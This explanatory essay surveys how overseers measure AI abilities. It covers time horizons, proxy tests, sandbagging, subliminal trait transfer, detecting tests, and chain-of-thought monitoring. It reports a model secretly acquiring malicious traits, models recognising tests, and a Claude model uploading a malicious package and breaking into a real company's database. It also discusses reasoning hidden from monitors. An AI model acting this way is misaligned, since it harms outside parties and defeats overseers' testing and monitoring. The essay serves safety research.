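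METR measures something different, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Experts attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve to a model's results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has roughly the form

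chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If b is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as its horizon.

Human time is easy to understand and does not change when new models appear, whereas Epoch AI's index shifts slightly as new results come in. Horizons measured in human time have also grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. Faisal reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for late 2026, which would mean about tenfold growth in a year.

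The long horizons are also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set METR was then using had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only five of these, and it mostly estimated the rest. The November update added much longer tasks, but its title still describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

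A bigger problem for an overseer is that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model will fail it. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Only the remaining third had the mixed results you would expect from a 50% horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that human time has almost no relation to difficulty for AI on tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person fifteen times as long may be no harder for a model. Outside it, the relation is close to what METR assumes.

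METR expects horizons to vary enormously between fields, and says that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The scale also does not work for tasks that no person can do, because they have no human time. METR does not count searching ten million words for a few facts as a long task, since many people could share the work. That is sensible if the aim is to measure sustained effort, but it means a model gets little credit for a kind of search it may do far better than any one person.

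### Thresholds and arguments from inability

Many AI companies have promised to take extra precautions when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. The plans often describe that level by comparison with a person. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. An OpenAI threshold compared a model's effect to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

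These descriptions are easy to understand and help readers picture the consequences, since everyone knows roughly what a company could do with a thousand more engineers. But as Pachocki argued, a model can be dangerous without matching a person at everything. Morris and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers spend much of their time programming, so a model that is excellent at programming but has few original ideas could speed up their research considerably. It would not replace an entry-level researcher, who needs original ideas as well. It is also hard to tell how close a model is to such a threshold. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of capability has equal steps, so a small rise in a benchmark score can accompany a large rise in ability, or the reverse.

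In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main ways a developer might argue that a system is safe. The simplest is inability, meaning the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Testers can't usually prove this by letting it try, so they often use a proxy, which is an easier or safer task they expect a dangerous system to pass. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, one of its proxies for automated research was a set of programming problems that take people several hours. A score below half was evidence that the model had not reached the threshold.

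Failing an easier test is stronger evidence that an AI lacks a harder ability when the two abilities are more closely correlated. In an invented example with 1,000 people and 1,000 AI systems, half of each group fail a proxy test on finding simple flaws in software, and a quarter of each group can break into a well-defended network.

| Proxy test | People who can break in | People who can't | AI systems that can break in | AI systems that can't |
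|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 5 | 495 | 100 | 400 |
| Passed | 245 | 255 | 150 | 350 |

Five of the 500 people who fail can break in (1%), compared with 100 of the 500 AI systems that fail (20%). The pass rate is the same in both groups and the dangerous ability is equally common, but the correlation between passing and having the ability is about 0.55 for the people and 0.12 for the AI systems. Failing therefore lowers the chance of being able to break in from 25% to 1% for a person, but only to 20% for an AI system. A regulator who approved 20 AI systems because they had failed the test should expect four of them to be able to break in.

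More proxies would help, but slowly. If the tests are independent, each failure multiplies the odds that the AI system has the ability by 0.75, so it would take about twelve failures to bring the chance down to 1%. Real tests are seldom independent, because one weakness can cause many failures. Toner describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini ran an online shop and reported many technical faults, nearly all of which came from its inability to click on the right part of the screen. A dozen failures at tests that require clicking might be evidence of only that weakness.

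The 20% figure may well be too high for an ordinary general-purpose model that resembles earlier ones, because the benchmark studies found fairly strong correlations among such models. It is more plausible for a specialised system or a model trained in a new way, which are also the systems whose abilities an overseer is least able to guess.

A stronger version of the argument from inability doesn't use correlations. If a harder task includes the easier one as an unavoidable step, a system that can't do the easier one can't do the harder one either. But it is hard to know which steps are unavoidable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which models use one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. A model that can't store new memories can keep a whole code base in the text it is working on, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. A tester would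 therefore be wrong to conclude that these models can't manage a large software project because they lack long-term memory, even though the same inference would be right for people.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system, with a few brilliant abilities and many gaps, is less likely to escape human control than one with no gaps, because it might still need a person's help. Planning a biological attack, for instance, takes reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge together. They also suggest that overseers should watch the level of a system's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. Their argument is convincing for a system acting alone, but much less so if a criminal is using the system, because the criminal can do the easy parts himself.

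### Better evidence of inability

An alternative is to test the dangerous ability itself, which removes the need to guess which abilities occur together. Letting a model make a pathogen would be too dangerous, so testers measure how much it helps novices with parts of the work. To test hacking, they ask it to attack networks built for the purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule the danger out. That is safer than assuming an ability is absent until a test detects it. Direct tests also become less reliable if a model recognises that it is being tested.

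Another option is to train the model on a task before concluding that it can't do it. A model may fail because it has misunderstood the format, or because its usual training discourages it from trying. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password, and found that further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. If a model still fails after a serious attempt of this kind, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. It still isn't proof, because the model may have another way to do the task, as with large parities. Demonstrations have to come from someone who can do the task, so they can't be used for an ability with no human analogue. Trial and error may still work in that case if a computer can recognise success.

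In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues on the ADeLe Team try to replace the human order of difficulty with something that applies to any kind of mind. They chose 18 capabilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning about quantities and knowledge of particular sciences, and experts wrote a scale for how much of each a task demands. Rating every question in a benchmark shows what the benchmark tests, which is often not what its name suggests. Nine of the 14 benchmarks they checked got a validity score of zero. A model that fails a test of "reasoning" may lack some piece of knowledge rather than the ability to reason.

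Testers also use these ratings to build a profile of each model, plotting its success rate against the level of each demand to see where it starts to fail. To predict whether the model will succeed at a task it has never tried, they compare the profile with the task's demands. The team scored these predictions for 15 models by the chance that the method gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. On entirely new kinds of task, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across the models. That is good enough to help testers choose what to test next, but nowhere near good enough to certify that a model can't do something catastrophic.

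The 18 capabilities still come from theories of human and animal minds, so the list could be missing an ability that neither people nor animals have. But unlike a single total score, a profile predicts where a model should fail, so it would help testers notice unexplained successes like the one Spallanzani saw in bats. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and the team has asked other researchers to help extend the method to newer systems, including agents that work on long tasks and models that handle images and sound.

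## Can AI systems use signals that people cannot perceive?

In 2018, medicine had an unexplained success like that of Spallanzani's bats. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained neural networks to estimate patients' risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They also had the networks predict other facts in the patients' records, including sex. Eye doctors look at such photographs every day, but they knew of no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's. The network predicted sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. On this measure, which the ADeLe Team also used for its predictions, guessing scores 0.5.

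### Sex and race in medical images

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had replicated the result yet. The signal was real but weaker in other data. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93 with photographs from UK Biobank, a British health database. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network correctly classified 86.5% of the Biobank photographs but only 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of patients and reached an AUC of only 0.80.

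People could have found part of this signal without AI. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* used ordinary regression to combine features that eye doctors already knew how to measure, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye). This gave an AUC of 0.78 for young adults. Women's discs were more oval, for example, and one of their arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. Doctors had little reason to look for such differences because they already know the patient's sex. People may lack this skill only because it was not worth having, although nobody has shown that a person could reach 0.97.

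Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Body-mass index and disease did not explain the result, since body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55 and the patients' diseases 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the team filtered out the broad light and dark shapes until a person could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

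It is still unclear what these systems detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound could predict age and sex at new hospitals, but their predictions of race carried over poorly and seemed to depend on other known differences between the groups of patients. In 2024 William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process chest X-rays also influences predictions of race. Some of the signal may therefore come from the hospital's equipment and practices rather than the patient's body, in which case simple statistics on the machine's settings could reveal it.

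A diagnostic model can still use a patient's race after a hospital deletes it from the records and checks that no doctor can see it in the images. The hospital can compare the model's errors across racial groups without knowing which signal the model uses.

### Patterns in pixels

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs also contain useful patterns that people don't notice. They called a pattern useful if it helps to tell, for example, cats from dogs, and robust if it still helps after someone changes every picture slightly, in whatever way hurts the pattern most. Ears and whiskers are fairly robust. Other useful patterns are so faint that changes too small to see can make them point to the wrong animal.

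To test whether a network could learn from the faint patterns alone, the team took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph very slightly so that an existing network put it in a different, randomly chosen category, then changed its label to match. To a person, the labels looked random, since a photograph of an obvious dog might now be labelled "cat". But a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63% of ordinary photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also appear in photographs of real cats.

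People are slightly sensitive to such changes. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The participants chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. This sensitivity is far too weak for people to check a network's training data by eye.

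### Recognising authors

A piece of writing contains many signals that its readers can see but seldom use. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, other samples or a list of candidates. Their strongest evidence came from 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. When the team added the conference's public list of reviewers to the prompt, accuracy on a sample rose to 76%.

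The models can identify people whose other writing was probably in their training data. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the user behind 69% of comments from users with over 500 posts in the same forum in the past year, but only 2% from users with none. Its reported confidence was also a good guide to when it was right, as answers with at least 25% confidence were correct 87% of the time.

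People can often recognise a friend's emails or a favourite novelist's prose. Simple statistics can also identify a writer from a short list of candidates. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of common words such as "upon" to attribute twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist* to James Madison. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on each of eight authors and found that each model predicted its own author's unseen text best. The new models can recognise the writing of thousands of strangers at once, which no human reader could do.

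Many of the clues that the models cite are easy to check. Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for a *Nature* journal partly from British spelling, slightly non-native grammar and a specialist view about economic growth and wellbeing. Anonymising a text is therefore difficult, because an editor would have to remove its ideas as well as its style. Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite texts to disguise the author but keep the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 then named the author of 10.4% of the Reddit comments, down from 16.8%. For a set of private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that rewriting works well when the AI system that identified the author also explains which features to change.

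The most awkward consequence for overseers may be that a model could identify them from their writing. If it can tell that a well-known safety researcher wrote its instructions, it has a clue that it is being tested.

### Subliminal learning

In all these cases, the signal is related to the thing it reveals. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described a stranger case in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the rest. The student was never given the instruction about owls. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students named owls as their favourite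 animal over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before.

Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. As a control, they trained other students on numbers from a teacher given no instruction about animals, and these students did not come to prefer owls. So the effect depended on which teacher produced the numbers.

Worse traits spread the same way. The team made a teacher malicious by training it to write insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done. They then had it write numbers, and also removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none and students of harmless teachers gave fewer than 1%. Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one answer, given to a user who was tired of her husband. The traits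 also passed through computer code and worked answers to school mathematics problems.

The numbers do not seem to contain a coded message about owls that a clever enough reader could find. When the team put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it did not start to prefer owls, and models asked to detect the trait in the data could not do so reliably. Transmission also usually failed when the teacher and student were different models, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the team learned had started from the same weights. A person has no such weights to adjust, so this is among the clearest cases of a signal that no person can use, though most AI systems cannot use it either.

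### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, v. For a particular input, let g be the list of slopes that give the effect of each weight on the output. The argument then has three steps:

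1. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g·v, which is each slope times the change in that weight, added up.
2. The student learns to copy the teacher by reducing the square of this difference. Gradient descent therefore changes the student's weights by 2η(g·v)g, where η sets the size of the step.
3. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, we multiply the two together and get 2η(g·v)².

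A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer unless g·v is zero. For example, suppose a model has two weights, v is (0.1, 0.2) and g is (2, −3). Then g·v is −0.4, and the student moves in proportion to −0.4 × (2, −3), or (−0.8, 1.2). The first weight moves the wrong way, but the second moves the right way by enough to outweigh it, since −0.8 × 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.2 is 0.16.

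This argument holds whatever the input is about. If one step of training gave the teacher its trait, then v is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so a student that moves even partly in that direction acquires some of the trait. A student that starts from different weights has different slopes, so step 3 multiplies two unrelated numbers, and their product can be negative.

The theorem covers only a single small step, not how far the student will go in thousands of steps. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because an instruction changes a teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. Nature Asia reports that the researchers still considered the mechanism unclear and acknowledged that traits such as a favourite animal are simple.

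Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of training that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to add to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent patterns it can contain. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. For most animals, it also depended on the student having the same standing instructions in training and in the test. At rank 32, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the team left out the usual sentence identifying the model as Qwen, the figure was 12.9%.

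These results are good evidence that subliminal learning doesn't always happen when one model learns from another. But with different standing instructions and a rank of 8, the wolf figure reached 97.9%, so someone who wanted to plant a trait could look for settings that work. OpenAI also doesn't publish how it trains models for customers, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation holds for the GPT models, which showed the effect most reliably in the original study.

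Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, and they filter out harmful passages first. The filter may be a person, a list of banned words or another model, but it usually checks a passage's meaning. Subliminal learning shows that a harmful trait can reach the new model even when every passage gets through such a filter.

### Does a realistic test look realistic to a model?

Safety testers often put a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could blackmail someone, and see what it does. If the scene looks real to them, they may assume it also looks real to the model.

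In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, while people scored 0.92. On transcripts of models working as agents, the highest score by a model was 0.95. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that models and people largely agreed about which scenes seemed authentic. The signs of a test included testing jargon, a tool for submitting answers, and unusually formal conversation. A careful tester could have noticed all of these, so models had not yet shown that they could detect tests from signals people cannot perceive.

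Models have since become better at detecting tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. The transcripts were different, so we can't compare these scores directly with the human AUC of 0.92. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

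Li and colleagues found a less obvious cue when they asked six models how likely each of a set of conversations was to be a test. All the conversations came from real use, but all six models judged those written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model had written the conversation explained 11% of the variation in the answers, although it should have explained none. An AI system's style can therefore make a scene seem more or less real to a model. Many tests contain emails written by an AI system or tools that one simulates, and Desai and colleagues found that the best models recognise about 97% of fully AI-written texts. A model could therefore easily doubt a scene that a person finds convincing.

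This already makes test results harder to interpret. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios because the model had often written that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). The testing organisation Apollo Research reports in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra wrote that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. Transformer points out that Astra may recognise tests more often than these rates indicate, because it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models.

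Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't write this down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a simple formula to the internal activity of six models. The formula could separate test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUC above 0.7. Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

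### Mistaking the internet for a test

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 spent much of the exercise trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, apparently to check it for security problems. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

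Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet around it was simulated, and it clearly identified the system as real at only 1% of its steps. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. The model could perceive the evidence, and so could a person. The 79% would mean less if the copies also mistook many simulated outputs for real ones, but such a large gap suggests that the model's earlier commitments affected how it interpreted the evidence.

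Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as it had before. A line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

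Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing. It found only weak evidence that the model's internal state contradicted what the model wrote. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. In another, an unnamed research model at first concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet, but stopped when it realised this was wrong.

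A tester therefore needs to know how a model interprets its surroundings as well as what it can detect. Mythos 5 could recognise a real system when asked about it, yet it acted as if it hardly mattered whether the system was real. A model that recognises a test might likewise act as if that hardly mattered. A model's explanation can also mislead an overseer. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the same behaviour reliably.

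### Detectors, records and real usage

Overseers don't have to perceive a signal themselves if a machine can detect it. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for the detection company Pangram, tested the company's detector on 9,687 human-written texts, and it wrongly flagged none. At a similar false-positive rate, it caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Detectors like this could help a developer keep AI-written prose out of training data. They are less useful against subliminal learning, because the danger depends on whether the teacher and student share a starting model. Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google models, but it never correctly named the exact version of a model released in 2026. There is also no reason to think that a detector trained on prose would work on lists of numbers.

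Records of where data came from would address the problem more directly. If a developer knows which model wrote each item, it can avoid training a new model on the output of a closely related model that has behaved badly, even if that output looks innocent. This is practical for data the developer generates itself but much harder for text from the web, where AI wrote about 31% of the better-quality text in August 2026, according to figures that Desai and colleagues cite. Web text may carry less risk, though, because it comes from many models and many people, and Simon Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that just paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress subliminal learning.

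Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to a coding agent, restored the files and conversation as they were, and had GPT-6 Astra take the next turn, with another AI model simulating the tools. A third model, asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's invented scenes. The rate was 0.76% in the original transcripts, which came from several models.

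Even with the suspicious cases removed, Astra's serious misbehaviour was about 57% less common than its predecessor's, so the improvement does not seem to be entirely due to Astra recognising the test. But such tests can include only situations that users have already created. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A sample of ordinary office work would probably not contain one.

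## How much can an AI work out without writing its reasoning down?

Most people know 7 times 8 by heart, but to multiply 347 by 286 they need paper, or at least have to talk themselves through the steps, because working memory holds only a few items at once. Many overseers hope that language models have a similar limit. If a model can't think through a long plan without writing parts of it in its chain of thought, anyone who reads the chain of thought should see the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, makes the best-known case for relying on this. The paper calls it a "fragile opportunity", and how fragile it is depends on how much a model can work out before it writes anything.

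### Serial steps in a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each one. Each layer updates every token's list, using the output of the layer below for that token and the ones before it. After the top layer, the model chooses the next token. Results only move up the stack during this process, so a model with 100 layers can take only about 100 steps in a row, each depending on the one before, to produce one token. Within each step, it does an enormous number of calculations in parallel.

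A model reads each token it writes as new input, which brings the written result back to the first layer. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore take about a million steps in sequence (10,000 × 100). The model can also use unwritten results from earlier tokens, but it can't build on them indefinitely, because each result is available only to the layers above the one that produced it. If the model reaches a result at layer 80, later tokens can use it only in the last 20 layers.

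A layer is a crude unit, since one layer may do more than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count simple operations on at most two numbers instead. Adding up four numbers takes two rounds, because the model can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of such operations between two points where people can read what it is doing. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, working on a text of T tokens, they calculated a depth of at most

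11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

which comes to 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so a longer prompt gives a model almost no extra depth.

### What limited depth rules out

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit of fixed depth and manageable size can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass. Their proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows only slowly with the length of the text. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't solve certain simple problems for inputs of every length. One example is working out where five cups end up after n rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal then showed that writing out steps removes this limit, because a transformer that can write enough tokens can solve any problem that an ordinary computer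 can solve in a feasible time.

These theorems don't establish how large a problem has to be before a particular model fails. For any fixed number of layers, some number of rearrangements should be too many, but that number may be huge. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one, so a network could combine the first with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the results in pairs. A thousand rearrangements would take ten rounds this way. Bingbin Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers learn shallow shortcuts for tasks of this kind, although the shortcuts often fail on unfamiliar inputs.

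A network can also remember answers, as people do with 7 times 8. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a big enough table can replace any calculation. A table covering every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts would need about 10³⁰ entries, so a model can't memorise the whole of a large problem, but it can memorise pieces that come up often.

Planning may be harder to shorten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of planning ahead when the results of actions are uncertain. That should encourage overseers, who care especially about plans. But this result, too, concerns problems of unlimited size, and a plan with a few steps might fit easily within a hundred layers.

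### How much does reading the chain of thought help?

Reading the chain of thought has often helped overseers a great deal. In one test from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to spot sabotage in records of AI agents at work. With the threshold set so that about 1.5% of innocent records were flagged, it caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions, and 99% when it also saw their chains of thought.

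In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI devised three kinds of evaluation to test this more broadly. In the first, testers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor has to tell from the chain of thought whether they did. In the second, the monitor has to say how the model reached a correct answer. In the third, it has to predict some property of the answer, such as whether the model cheated. A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that raises alarms at random can't average more than 0.25.

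OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such evaluations in 24 environments, and reports that reading the reasoning worked far better than looking at outputs alone. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a larger model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model would have similar ability and be easier to monitor, but it would use more computing power.

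### Does the text reflect the real computation?

A model's written reasoning sometimes leaves out information that changed its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

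That is less damning than it sounds, because a model doesn't need written steps to copy an answer from its prompt. Monitoring should work better when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2025 on such tasks, in which models struggled to succeed without a monitor noticing.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, tested how well a model's internal activity at one point predicted its later reasoning. They found that models mostly planned only a short way ahead, which suggests the models were working things out as they wrote rather than writing up a finished plan. But the study came out in February, before models that can work out much more without writing it down.

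### Measuring ability without written reasoning

Testers can measure this ability by making a model answer immediately. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tested this on competition mathematics. He estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, the measure METR uses, at about 3.5 minutes. The horizon had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by autumn 2026.

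GPT-6 Astra seems able to work out much more than earlier models without writing its reasoning down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested it for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The previous best was about six minutes.

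*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, with 37 sets. Here are some of the models' scores when they had to answer immediately.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| PhD-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
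| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and some of its largest gains were on tasks that seem to need many steps in a row. Its time horizon is hard to calculate because it scored at least 98% on ten sets and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. On 31 sets with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with no upper limit to the uncertainty. When the testers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from eight minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. They had previously predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

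A reader correctly objected that the zeros were an assumption, and the testers conceded that this was a big limitation. Still, it is hard to believe that Astra could do a 32-hour task without writing anything down when it fails most sudokus. Horizons also varied widely among the 16 task sets with usable results, from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for one monitoring task. The typical horizon was only two to three minutes, excluding the sets Astra had mastered. For an 80% chance of success, the overall horizon was about a minute and a half. Astra can therefore sometimes do a lot without writing its reasoning down, but not reliably.

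The amount of text is also a poor guide to the amount of thinking. When the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points, even though the numbers were irrelevant. The extra tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, with almost no increase in depth. On a test of strategic reasoning, shorter lists of numbers made Astra do worse.

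Commenters on the estimate disagreed about whether a quarter of an hour of unwritten reasoning is dangerous. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that an hour isn't enough to plan an ambitious project or get past good monitors, provided that AI companies are competent, which he doubted. Both could be right about different plans. A long project needs intermediate results, and an ordinary transformer has to write most of those down. But a model with a settled aim might work out the same short plan again each time it needed it, without having to store anything.

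### Reasoning in internal vectors

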